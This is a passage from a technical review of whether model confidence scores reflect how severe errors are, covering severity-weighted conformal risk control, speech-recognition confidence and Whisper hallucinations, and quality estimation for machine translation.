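Suppose n = 999, B = 25 and α = 0.1. The total loss can be at most 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. The unseen output accounts for 25 of this, so the sample can contain at most three wrong doses or 75 harmless errors. If every error had a loss of 1, the same target would allow 99 errors in the sample, however dangerous they were.

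The proof assumes that the new output and the n earlier ones are in random order, so each of the n + 1 outputs is equally likely to be the new one. The expected loss on the new output is therefore the average loss over all of them. The new output's loss is unknown, so the method assumes it is the maximum possible, which keeps the average within the target.

The random order is a restriction because new outputs have to come from the same source as the labelled ones. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) applied language model thresholds from one dataset to another, and the error exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers.

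The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is useless, because the procedure then withholds nearly every output. Meeting the target therefore doesn't show that confidence tracks harm. Judging that requires knowing how many outputs the system can still release while meeting the target.

Kotte proves a limit on this. Let μ be the average loss if the system releases everything, and M the maximum loss. If μ is above the target α, any method that keeps the average loss of released outputs within α must withhold at least

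(μ − α)/(M − α)

of the outputs. Suppose 2% of outputs contain a wrong dose with a cost of 25 and the rest are correct, so that μ = 0.5. A target of 0.1 then requires withholding only 1.6% of outputs, provided the score ranks the wrong doses last. With a score unrelated to harm, the average loss of released outputs would stay at 0.5 however many the system withheld.

Kotte's limit applies to the average over released outputs, but the four steps control the average over all outputs. If a system releases one output in a hundred and the released outputs have an average loss of 5, the average over all outputs is only 0.05. Users would probably care more about the average over released outputs. But a stricter threshold can raise that average, for example by removing correct outputs and keeping a confident error. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their guarantee can fail by an arbitrary amount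 when a stricter threshold can raise the loss.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves a weaker guarantee for the error rate among released outputs. The error rate can exceed the target by an amount that depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one labelled output is left out. That amount could be large if a few harmful errors determined the threshold.

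Weighting errors by severity can also change how many outputs a system can release. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) examines models that answer questions about medical images, and gives questions of low, moderate and high potential harm weights of 1, 3 and 9. Compared with equal weights, these weights roughly halved the share of the weighted workload that the models could answer within a 20% error limit on one dataset, and slightly increased it on another. The ranking of confidence methods barely changed.

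### Why rare, severe errors need large samples

Severity weighting requires more labelled data as the maximum loss B increases. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, point out that the procedure has to use its most cautious setting whenever n + 1 is less than B/α, where n is the number of labelled outputs and α is the target risk. With a maximum loss of 100 and a target of 0.1, it can't release anything until there are at least 999 labelled outputs. With a maximum loss of 105, roughly the highest in UtilityBench, and a target of 0.01, it needs about 10,500.

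Dividing every cost by the maximum, as *CHOIR* (2026) does for injuries in car crashes, keeps the loss between 0 and 1. But it doesn't reduce the sample size needed, because the target shrinks by the same factor. Researchers also can't use the largest cost in their sample as the maximum, B, because a worse error might come later.

Aldirawi and Guo prove that other methods face the same problem. Suppose 99 labelled outputs contain no errors, the maximum cost is 25 and the target is an expected loss of at most 0.1. These outputs could still have come from a process in which exactly one output in every hundred is an error with the maximum cost. The next output would be that error 1% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.25. A fixed rule that uses only these 99 outputs therefore can't release the next one and still guarantee the target. The proof doesn't cover methods that use additional data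 or make further assumptions.

*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) reduces the problem by improving on the standard procedure, which assumes the same maximum loss at every threshold even though a cautious setting may rule out the largest losses. A hospital could also send every drug dose to a reviewer regardless of its score, which would lower the maximum loss for everything else.

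Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, show that accounting for severity can help, but that safety is difficult to prove. They used image classifiers' probabilities to choose medical actions, and penalized harmful actions more heavily as the predicted probability of severe disease rose. On chest X-rays, this penalty reduced the share of severe cases for which the system recommended no action from 4.68% to 0.54%, but the average loss from its decisions, which also counted other poor choices of action, rose from 0.39 to 1.18.

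This is evidence on the third question, whether confidence becomes useful for judging harm once it is combined with severity. The result depended on the penalties that Li and Yu set with help from clinicians. When the researchers halved the penalties for harmful actions on severe cases, the error rate was 3.05%.

Proving a low error rate was harder. On images of skin lesions, the system made no harmful errors in 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, but the upper bound on its error rate was still 21.6%. With no errors in n cases, the bound is 1 − η^(1/n), where η is the accepted chance of a false assurance. Li and Yu used an η of about 0.00004 because they were testing many policies and groups at once. Even a single test with the usual η of 0.05 would have given a bound of 6.9%.

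Certifying an overall error rate of at most 1% would have required between 918 and 1,233 severe cases with no errors, depending on the dataset, but only 65 to 366 severe cases were available. If one case in a hundred is severe, finding 1,000 severe cases takes about 100,000 labelled examples.

An average also treats one error with a loss of 100 the same as a hundred errors with a loss of 1. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method to conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. This is closer to what people fear from severe errors, but it needs even more data, since a sample of 1,000 outputs has only ten in its worst 1%. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that researchers least often observe the events that determine this figure.

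### When a safe average hides a dangerous group

Even when the average loss is bounded, one group of outputs can be much more dangerous than the rest. Suppose a recogniser produces 950 ordinary phrases with an average loss of 0.01 and 50 drug doses with an average loss of 1.5. The overall average is 0.085, which meets a target of 0.1, but the average for drug doses is fifteen times that target.

Group-conditional methods set a separate target and threshold for each group. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this on multiple-choice questions. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials after a moderate change in the mix of groups. With separate thresholds by topic and difficulty, two of the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials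 on a set of science questions, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

On a harder set of questions, these two models either refused every question or still exceeded the limit in some group. The study counted all errors equally, so it shows that separate thresholds can protect groups with more errors, but not whether they protect groups that face more harmful errors.

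The same method could protect drug doses if they formed their own group, but each group needs enough data of its own. With a maximum loss of 25 and a target of 0.1, the procedure needs at least 249 labelled doses. If doses make up 5% of outputs, that means labelling about 5,000 outputs. Overlapping groups increase the amount of data needed, because ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations. Aldirawi and Guo avoid splitting the data so finely by calibrating each original group separately and combining the resulting sets of possible answers. This keeps the guarantee for every group, but the combined sets can be larger than necessary.

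Li and Yu withhold the safety claim for any group that is too small. On the skin-lesion images, they could certify an error rate of at most 5% for severe cases overall and for melanoma, but not for squamous-cell carcinoma.

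## Speech recognition: scores compared with errors in real transcripts

Speech recognition should be a good place to test whether confidence scores reflect how serious an error is. Many recognisers score every word they write, and a correct transcript made by a person shows which words are wrong. Some researchers have compared scores with errors across hundreds of thousands of words, and others have graded transcription errors by severity, but no speech recognition study seems to have done both for the same errors. The closest evidence comes from hallucinations, fluent text with no basis in the audio.

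### Nine recognisers

Kuhn and colleagues ran nine recognisers on 90 three-minute English recordings and aligned the 810 transcripts with the correct text. They flagged every word whose confidence fell below a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged words that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong words that were flagged.

| Recogniser | Word error rate | Average confidence | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
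|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| IBM | 15% | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.83 |

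Roughly half of the flagged words were correct, and roughly half of the errors went unflagged. With Amazon's precision and recall, a 1,000-word transcript with 80 wrong words would have about 86 flagged words, of which 45 would be errors and 41 false alarms. The other 35 errors would not be flagged.

The 41 false alarms make up nearly half of what the reviewer has to check, but they barely affect the score's AUROC of 0.87 because they are only about 4% of the 920 correct words. According to *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation for End-To-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022), AUROC looks unreasonably high for modern recognisers because they get most words right.

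The precision and recall figures are also a best case, because Kuhn and colleagues used the correct text to find the best threshold for each transcript, which nobody can do in practice. For Whisper, OpenAI's open recogniser, the best threshold averaged 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.22 between transcripts, so a fixed threshold would do worse.

The scores were more useful for finding bad transcripts than for finding misrecognised words. For IBM and Deepgram, the correlation between a transcript's average confidence and its word error rate was below −0.8, but for AssemblyAI it was −0.42. Average confidence was not a reliable way to compare recognisers. Google and Whisper both averaged 0.94, but Google's error rate was three times as high.

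All of these results concern correctness. Kuhn and colleagues didn't grade errors by severity, so the figures in the table can't show whether the 35 missed errors in the example were filler words or drug doses.

### Words that are missing

The analysis also left out the 7,489 deleted words, which have no scores. Judging by the recognisers' average error rates, the transcripts contained around 41,500 errors, so deletions were about 18% of them.

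Dropping the word "not" is an obviously dangerous transcription error. *SITAR* (2026), which proposes a measure of how far transcription errors distort a situation, includes a sentence saying that Maya will not attend a meeting. Without the "not", the sentence means that she will. In another example, a speaker booking a flight is not worried about the price, and dropping the "not" reverses the reason but leaves the booking unchanged. Both errors delete a single word, so no word-level score can flag either of them.

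The way researchers prepare transcripts can hide this problem. Kuhn and colleagues expanded contractions before comparing the texts, so "isn't" became "is not". If a recogniser wrote "is" where the speaker said "isn't", the comparison would show "is" as correct and "not" as missing. Flagging "is" for its low confidence score would then have counted as a false alarm.

Negations are common enough for this to matter. In *InterView-C* (2026), a collection of survey interviews held in virtual reality, 281 of 1,422 sampled sentences (about 20%) contained a negation.

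Recent speech recognisers still leave out words, sometimes many. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven systems in October and November 2026. On English read aloud in a quiet room, the systems missed 1.1–2.7% of words. On whispered English, four of them missed 26–32%. The whispered test had only 16 clips from one speaker, but the same four systems also missed 7–31% of words in whispered recordings of 107 other people. Some transcripts omitted the last few words of a clip, which leaves no visible gap. The researchers work for a company that makes dictation software, but they released their English recordings and all the transcripts.

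A separate model can try to predict where words are missing. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) mentions confidence modules that do this as well as score words. Without such a module, a reviewer who checks only low-scoring words will find omissions only by chance.

### How a harmful error could get a high score

A recogniser such as Whisper predicts each token from the audio and the text it has already written. If the audio is unclear, the text has more influence, and a word that fits the sentence can get a high probability even though nobody said it. This could cause three kinds of harmful error: the recogniser could replace a rare name or drug with a common word, replace a number or negation with a plausible alternative, or write a sentence where there was only silence.

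Speech recognizers can give wrong words high confidence scores. Huo and colleagues tested a medium-sized version of Whisper on 400 sentences at different noise levels. When the speech was 5 to 10 decibels louder than the noise, 5.0% of all tokens were wrong and had a score of at least 0.7. This rose to 11.1% when the noise was 5 to 18 decibels louder than the speech. They had removed obvious hallucinations, so most of these errors were misheard words.

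They then trained a small network to find overconfident tokens and lower their scores, which reduced the 11.1% to 6.6%. But the errors were hardly any easier to separate from correct tokens. Before the correction, a threshold that rejected 28.8% of correct tokens would also have accepted 28.8% of errors, and afterwards both figures were 27.8%. Better calibration would still help someone calculate expected harm. The experiment didn't show which words were wrong, so it can't establish whether names, numbers and negations were among the confident errors.

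There is good evidence that recognisers make more mistakes on names than on other words. *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) explains that names are often missing from the training data and often don't follow normal pronunciation rules. Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven systems, and all of them wrote names correctly less often than other words. Deepgram had the largest gap, at 9.7 percentage points, and the only one that remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The test had only 183 name words.

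Drug names could have the same problem. Behling (2026), in *MedWER*, notes that a transcript can get 95% of words right and still replace one drug with another, and offers a tool that counts errors in a fixed list of 19,373 medical terms. Important words that aren't rare can also be lost to common ones. In a transcript examined by Ellis and colleagues, a patient's "not throat" became "not so". Clinicians rated the error as significant because the transcript no longer ruled out a symptom.

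None of these studies reports the confidence scores of the wrong words, which may well have been low. *Learning Word-Level Confidence For Subword End-to-End ASR* (2021) describes using a trained confidence score to choose between two models when recognising rare words. That could help only if the score tended to fall when a model got a rare word wrong. So the idea that models get rare names wrong with high confidence is plausible but lacks supporting data.

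A transcript can also read fluently when a number is wrong or a word has been replaced by its opposite. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found that Whisper had written "huge" for "small" and 4.15 for a quarter past six. A reader without the recording would have little reason to doubt either result, but again there are no scores to show how confident Whisper was.

### Text invented over silence

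There is much more data on the third kind of error. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper large v3, the largest current version, on 301,317 recordings without speech. Whisper wrote words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of the invented text, probably because Whisper learned partly from video subtitles.

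Such rates depend heavily on the recordings and on what counts as a hallucination. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested the same model on 42 clips of room noise. The model produced words for 61.9% of the clips, but the rate rises to 100% if a lone full stop counts as a hallucination.

Whisper has a filter that should catch text invented when nobody is speaking. It computes a no-speech probability, which estimates the chance that nobody is talking, and the average log probability of the text. It discards a segment only if the first is high and the second is low. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that 86.88% of nearly 27,000 clips without speech passed this filter. The paper's explanation is that invented text often has a high average log probability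 and a low no-speech probability. The pass rate alone doesn't prove that both scores are misleading, because a clip passes if either one looks fine. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports that Whisper still produced text for 44.25% of 800 clips of everyday sounds when the no-speech probability was used with its default threshold.

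These experiments show that a recogniser's own signals can fail to flag entirely wrong text, but not that the failures are worse for harmful text. If a hallucinated "thank you" gets a high score and long invented stories get low ones, the scores could be bad at finding hallucinations overall but fairly good at finding dangerous ones.

### Finding hallucinations in real speech

Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, tested Whisper's signals on 3,611 short clips of speech from company earnings calls. Annotators had marked hallucinations in 858 of the outputs from Whisper large v3. Text counted as a hallucination only if it had no phonetic connection with the audio, so "50" for "15" would not qualify.

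The 858 cases are 23.8% of the outputs, but this isn't Whisper's normal rate. The dataset paper, *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), explains that the team chose clips on which seven recognisers disagreed, to find as many hallucinations as possible.

Jasiński and colleagues combined Whisper's average log probability and no-speech probability with a compression ratio, which rises when the text repeats itself. They trained a simple classifier to detect hallucinations from these three signals, and it reached an F1 of 23.6%. F1 combines precision P and recall R:

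F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

It is high only if both are high. A precision of 58.1% and a recall of 66.7%, for example, give an F1 of 62.1%.

Whisper's signals had an F1 of 23.6%, which is lower than flagging every output would have achieved. The other detectors' results imply that about 15% of the outputs in the test set contained hallucinations, so flagging every output would have had a precision of about 15%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 26%. F1 depends on where the threshold is set, however, and the signals might do better if judged by AUROC.

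The information needed to find many of the hallucinations was nevertheless inside the model. As Whisper writes, each of the 32 layers in its decoder, the part that produces the text, turns its input into a long list of numbers. Jasiński and colleagues built a probe, a separate network that reads these numbers while leaving Whisper unchanged:

1. They recorded the numbers from two middle layers for every token in an output, and how the numbers changed from one token to the next.
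2. They fed this sequence to a small network that reads it both forwards and backwards.
3. They trained the network on the annotators' labels to predict whether the output contained a hallucination.

The probe doesn't need the correct transcript, so it could work on new recordings. It reached an F1 of 65.5% in cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, and 62.1% on the separate test set. Simpler probes that Barański and colleagues describe in *HALAS* got 53.1% and 56.1%.

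This is the closest the speech research comes to testing whether confidence separates one kind of error from the rest. The test was whether Whisper's signals could distinguish hallucinations from both correct outputs and ordinary mishearings, and Jasiński and colleagues conclude that the signals didn't separate hallucinations from the general effects of poor audio. The probe did much better because its training labels identified hallucinations. Neither result measures severity, because the annotators gave an invented "okay" the same label they would give an invented diagnosis.

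Short hallucinations were the hardest to find. Jasiński and colleagues compared the probe with a language model and a classifier based on text features, both of which were given the correct transcript. All three missed 12% of the hallucinations, nearly all of them a single added word such as "was" or "The". Most of these are probably harmless, but an added "not" would be just as short and could reverse a sentence's meaning.

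### How many hallucinations are harmful

For *Careless Whisper* (2024), an early study of harmful transcription errors, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues sent 13,140 audio segments to OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023. The speakers were people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a comparison group without it. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained hallucinations, and the researchers judged 38% of these 312 transcripts to be harmful. Of the 312, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained false associations such as invented names or illnesses, and 8% implied a false authority. In one transcript, a speaker describing a boy with an umbrella appeared to say that someone had killed a number of people.

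Koenecke and colleagues found these cases by running the same audio twice and looking for differences, so they would have missed any hallucination that came out the same both times. They may also have found mostly hallucinations that were already doubtful according to Whisper's signals. Jasiński and colleagues explain that Whisper starts choosing words partly at random if these signals suggest that its first attempt was poor, which could have caused the differences between runs. This is only a guess, because Koenecke and colleagues didn't report confidence scores.

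By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 segments that had made Whisper hallucinate still did. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced no hallucinations on the same segments, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had selected the segments because Whisper failed on them, so the other services could easily have hallucinated on different audio.

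Later studies found hallucinations in other companies' models. In *HALAS*, three models from Nvidia hallucinated on 30–34% of the clips, compared with 24% for Whisper large v3. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested three newer recognisers on recordings that contained only noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR wrote text for 25.2% of the files and FunASR for 29.3%.

Developers can greatly reduce how often speech recognition invents words when no one is speaking. Zolkepli retrained Whisper on non-speech audio and on computer-generated speech containing its stock phrases, which cut the share of room-noise clips with invented words from 61.9% to 2.4%. But the retrained model still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without voices. In tests by Mansoor and colleagues, OpenAI's newer streaming version of Whisper wrote nothing for ten clips without speech, while its older service wrote text for all ten.

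Another common remedy is to remove silence before the audio reaches the recogniser. When Mansoor and colleagues did this with Silero, a popular speech detector, their own copy of Whisper stopped producing text for silent audio. But the share of whispered words it left out rose from 1.8% to 44.6%, because Silero misclassified much of the whispering as silence. This could make confidence scores less useful for avoiding harm, because omitted words, unlike invented ones, have no scores to check.

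Barański and colleagues also used a language model to grade the severity of the hallucinations in *HALAS*. In three of the recognisers, including Whisper large v3, just over a quarter of hallucinations seriously changed the meaning. In three others, including the older Whisper large v2, more than 38% did. This is close to the 38% that Koenecke and colleagues found, but the categories were different. Koenecke and colleagues counted "Thank you for watching!" as harmful because it implied that the speaker was making a video, whereas a scale based on changed meaning might well treat it as minor.

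A detector that found every hallucination would therefore flag a lot of harmless text. It would also miss errors such as a misheard drug dose.

### Recognisers compared by severity

Tholly, Wottawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark of French ASR Systems Based on Error Severity*, also graded ordinary errors. They ran ten recognisers on French television programmes, and a linguist sorted 1,125 errors into four levels by how easily a reader could work out the right word. A misspelling such as "gorila" is mild, but "a guerilla in the forest" when the speaker said "gorilla" is among the most serious errors, because nothing in the sentence suggests a mistake.

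The most accurate recogniser got 5.4% of words wrong, and the runner-up 7.0%. But the gravest errors affected 3.2% of the most accurate system's words and 2.2% of the runner-up's, so they made up about 59% of the first system's errors and 31% of the second's. The one-point difference in the rate of gravest errors is smaller than the 1.7 points that Tholly and colleagues considered statistically significant, and each system transcribed only about 1,000 of the words they graded. The result would need to be confirmed with more data and more than one annotator.

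If the pattern is real, the most accurate system's use of a separate language model probably explains it. The model chose between possible transcriptions, and the system made very few misspellings. Such a model replaces strings of letters that aren't words with words that fit the sentence, so when the replacement is wrong, the error is harder for a reader to notice. The same process might also raise the wrong word's confidence score, but the study didn't include these scores.

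### What a direct test would need

The missing study would be fairly easy to do because Kuhn and colleagues released their transcripts, which contain roughly 34,000 errors with confidence scores. If one error in twenty is severe, annotators could grade a random 2,000 and expect to find about 100 severe ones. If confidence were unrelated to severity, the AUROC for severe against mild errors would fall between about 0.44 and 0.56 in 95% of such samples. An AUROC of 0.65 would therefore be good evidence of a connection, even if noisy labels made the connection look weaker than it was.

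Someone could also rerun the open recognisers used for the *HALAS* dataset and record the probability of each invented word, because the dataset already labels hallucinations and Barański and colleagues published their settings. People would need to check the language model's severity grades, because its high agreement with itself over repeated runs shows only that it was consistent. The clips would also be unsuitable for estimating how often severe errors occur, because the researchers chose difficult ones.

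The comparison for medical terms, names and numbers should include correct words of the same type. Deletions would need a separate count, perhaps with the scores of the neighbouring words to see whether those scores fall when a word is missing.

Even a study like this could only measure how bad an error would be if nobody noticed it. Koenecke and colleagues give the example of "orchestra violence", which a reader would quickly recognise as a mistake for "orchestra violins". A wrong dose may look no different from a correct one, and a transcript alone can't show whether a nurse would have checked the dose against the prescription.

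## Translation: scores compared with annotated and planted errors

Researchers have graded translation errors by severity for years, so they can compare confidence scores with severity directly. Nobody seems to have done this for speech recognition. Translation studies use both the translation system's own probability for the words it produced and scores from a separate quality-estimation model, which is given the original and the translation. Quality-estimation scores are usually lower for severe errors than for mild ones, but the difference is small when the errors are real rather than planted. In one recent study of social media posts, severe mistranslations scored higher than error-free translations. There is much less evidence about the translation systems' own probabilities.

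A severe translation error can be short and fluent. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) cites Israel's arrest of a Palestinian because Facebook had translated "good morning" as "attack them".

A translation system's own confidence scores and the scores from a separate model can fail on different errors. A system that leaves out half a sentence may still give very high confidence to the words it kept, while a separate model can compare the translation with the original and detect the omission. But the separate model has to handle both languages well, and it often does badly on languages that were rare in its training data.

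### Why good translations can get low probabilities

*Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (Dinh and Niehues, 2026) gives the example of the German sentence "Ich werde anfangen", which can be translated as "I will begin" or "I will start". The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, so if the two verbs are equally common in the training data, neither can get more than 0.5, although both are right.

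A confidence score based on the geometric mean of word probabilities can rank a correct translation below a wrong one. Suppose a correct six-word translation has three words with a probability of 0.5, because each has an equally good synonym, and three with a probability of 1. Its geometric mean is 0.71. Another six-word translation has a wrong number with a probability of 0.6 and five words with a probability of 1, so its geometric mean is 0.92.

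Real systems spread their probability over a great many translations. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) drew 10,000 translations per sentence from an English–French system, which together covered only 24.9% of the total probability. The system was good for its time, and professional translators preferred its output to the human translation slightly more often than the reverse. Some of the spread comes from valid alternative translations, but Ott and colleagues also found that such systems give too much probability to poor ones.

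Dinh and Niehues tried to fix the problem by adding a second output layer that scores each word independently, so "begin" and "start" can both score highly. They used a language model called Tower to score other systems' translations and compared the scores with human quality ratings. On biomedical texts, the average correlation was 0.10 for ordinary probabilities, 0.33 for the new layer and 0.20 for COMETKiwi, a widely used quality-estimation model from 2022. On more general texts, the figures were 0.06, 0.22 and 0.38. COMETKiwi's training data resembled the general texts, which probably explains why it did best on those and not on the biomedical ones.

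Worse errors lower the human ratings more, so these correlations mix severity with correctness. They don't show whether the low confidence scores were on harmful errors.

Synonyms might matter less for words where a mistake would do the most harm, such as numbers and names. These usually have one right translation, so a low probability is more likely to mean a mistake there than for a word like "begin". A reviewer might therefore do better by comparing a number's score only with the scores of other numbers, but none of these studies tested that.

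### Hallucinations and omissions

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *HalOmi*, tested log probability on severe translation errors. Professional translators marked hallucinations and omissions in the output of NLLB, Meta's multilingual translation system, in 18 translation directions. The translators graded each error by whether it affected one or two words, at least three, or nearly the whole sentence. The dataset has 2,865 examples, according to *OTTAWA* (2024), a study that used it.

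Dale and colleagues then counted how often, in pairs of translations with different grades, each score ranked the one graded more serious as worse. This measure extends AUROC to more than two groups, so a value of 0.5 still means chance performance.

| Score | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| COMET-QE, a quality-estimation model | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| LaBSE, similarity in meaning to the original | 0.78 | 0.64 |
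| Contribution of each original word to the translation | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Log probability was fairly good at finding hallucinations but barely better than chance at finding omissions. An omitted phrase, like a word missing from a transcript, has no probability of its own. The best detector of omissions measured how much each word of the original had influenced the translation, since a word with no influence was probably left out.

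These figures come closer to testing severity than anything in the speech research, but the grades are based on the number of words affected, not the harm done. A dropped "not" would get the mildest grade. So would two words marked by annotators as a hallucination in a Spanish translation, although they were accurate and harmless. The translation had rendered "Speaker of the House" with the full name of the House of Representatives. Its log probability was −0.39, or an average probability of about 0.68 per token. The correct translation of the one-word text "Kemet." scored lower, with a log probability of −2.76, or 0.06 per token.

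The 0.79 may also not hold for ordinary translations, because Dale and colleagues chose many of the examples using the scores they were testing, including log probability. Many of the pairs compare an error with an error-free translation, so a score could do well without separating severe hallucinations from mild ones.

A system can also assign high probabilities when it copies the original text instead of translating it. Ott and colleagues found that in 1.1–2.0% of their training examples, the translation was mostly a copy of the original. Systems trained on such data rarely start to copy, but after about three copied tokens they assign each further copied token a probability close to 1. A long untranslated sentence could therefore have a high average probability.

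### Finding the worst translations

Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested whether adding a measure of uncertainty to a quality score makes it better at finding critical errors. They ran COMET, a model that predicts human quality ratings, 100 times on each translation, with random parts of the network switched off each time. The average score was the predicted quality, and the spread of the scores measured its uncertainty.

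For example, one system translated "that's not going to work" into Russian as roughly "that's not willing to work". Human raters scored it −0.815, but COMET alone gave it 0.586. The new method gave it 0.149, with a 95% interval from −0.92 to 1.22. The method assumes a bell curve, which implies a 39% chance that the true quality is below zero. A better translation of the same sentence scored 1.023, with an interval from 0.673 to 1.374, so the chance that its true quality was below zero was negligible.

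Glushkova and colleagues then ranked 5,049 English–German translations and tried to retrieve the worst 2%, or about 100. Since no human translation would be available in practice, they gave COMET another system's translation for comparison.

Ranking translations by the chance of poor quality gave higher precision than ranking by COMET's usual score, especially in short lists, and higher recall as the lists grew. Glushkova and colleagues plotted these results but gave no exact values. The advantage in recall shrank when they widened the target from the worst few per cent to the worst 20%.

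This shows that uncertainty helps find very bad translations, but "critical" here meant the lowest human score per word. Near the top of the list are five German versions of the headline "Vulnerable Dems air impeachment concerns to Pelosi". Some of them translate "air" as the German word for the gas. Any German reader would see that something was wrong. One six-word version had 17.67 penalty points, or 2.9 per word. A reversed safety warning in an otherwise perfect 20-word sentence would get 5 points under the usual weights, or 0.25 per word, and would probably not be in the worst 2%.

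Ranking by total points doesn't solve this, because long passages with many errors then fill the top of the list.

### Which words are wrong

A reviewer often needs to know which words to check. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 measures with human annotations in 12 translation directions. The table shows average precision, which summarises, across all possible thresholds for flagging a word, the share of flagged words that are wrong. Random guessing would have an average precision equal to the share of all words that annotators marked as wrong.

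| Score | DivEMT | WMT24 | QE4PE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Translator's probability | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Variation in that probability under dropout | 0.47 | not tested | 0.26 |
| XCOMET-XXL, yes-or-no labels | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| XCOMET-XXL, probabilities | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Another human editor, on average | not tested | not tested | 0.28 |

XCOMET, a separate model trained on annotated errors, gave the best scores, but only when Sarti and colleagues used its probabilities. In English–Italian translations, its usual yes-or-no labels found only 26–32% of the wrong words. The translation models' own probabilities were better than guessing, but most of the words they would have flagged in the WMT24 texts were correct.

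Sarti and colleagues didn't split any of these results by severity. In DivEMT and QE4PE, an error is any word that an editor changed, even if the change was a matter of taste. The WMT24 annotations do have severity levels, but they didn't use them in the analysis. The experiment therefore shows only how well the scores predict correctness.

For each word, XCOMET estimates the chance of a minor, a major and a critical error. Sarti and colleagues added the three together, which lost the information about severity. A word with a 50% chance of a minor error then ranks above one with a 30% chance of a critical error. If minor errors had a weight of 1 and critical errors a weight of 25, the two words would score 0.5 and 7.5, and the order would reverse. Whether weighting would help in practice depends on how accurate the model's estimates for critical errors are, which the study didn't measure.

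QE4PE has edits from six professionals per language. The scores matched the number of editors who changed a word better than they matched any one editor's choices, so some of the apparent failures come from disagreement between editors. But the number of editors who change a word doesn't measure how serious the error is, because all six may correct the same harmless typo.

### Planted errors

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by taking a good translation, inserting one error and measuring how far the score falls. Kanojia, Fomicheva and colleagues (2021) did this in *Pushing the Right Buttons*, using translations into English from five languages. They made some changes that kept the meaning, such as removing punctuation, and others that altered it, such as deleting "not".

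The best quality-estimation model's scores in their study fell on average by 0.01–0.06 after harmless changes and by 0.07–0.15 after harmful changes in meaning, depending on the language. But when they deleted negations, the scores fell only about as much as after harmless changes. Removing the "not" from a sentence reporting that a man "had not intended to offend Buddhism" lowered its score from 0.83 to 0.82. Merely swapping the punctuation marks in another sentence lowered its score from 0.81 to 0.69.

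The usual tests of quality estimation had missed this weakness because negation errors are rare. Only four of the 100 Nepali–English translations contained a negation.

In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) tested severity more systematically by inserting 35 kinds of change into translations from ten languages. They labelled most of the changes minor, major or critical, and produced about 31,000 examples. COMET-QE was more sensitive to repeated and misspelled words, which are minor errors, than to replaced names, which are critical, or even to a completely unrelated translation. *BLEU Meets COMET* (2023) used the same examples to test a version of COMET with extra information about individual words. That version was the most accurate for almost every severity group, but not for critical errors.

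The size of the drop in score matters. A model that lowers its score by 0.2 for a misspelling and 0.05 for a wrong name ranks both faulty translations below the original translation, so it passes a simple accuracy test. But a reviewer who starts with the lowest scores would see the misspelling before the wrong name.

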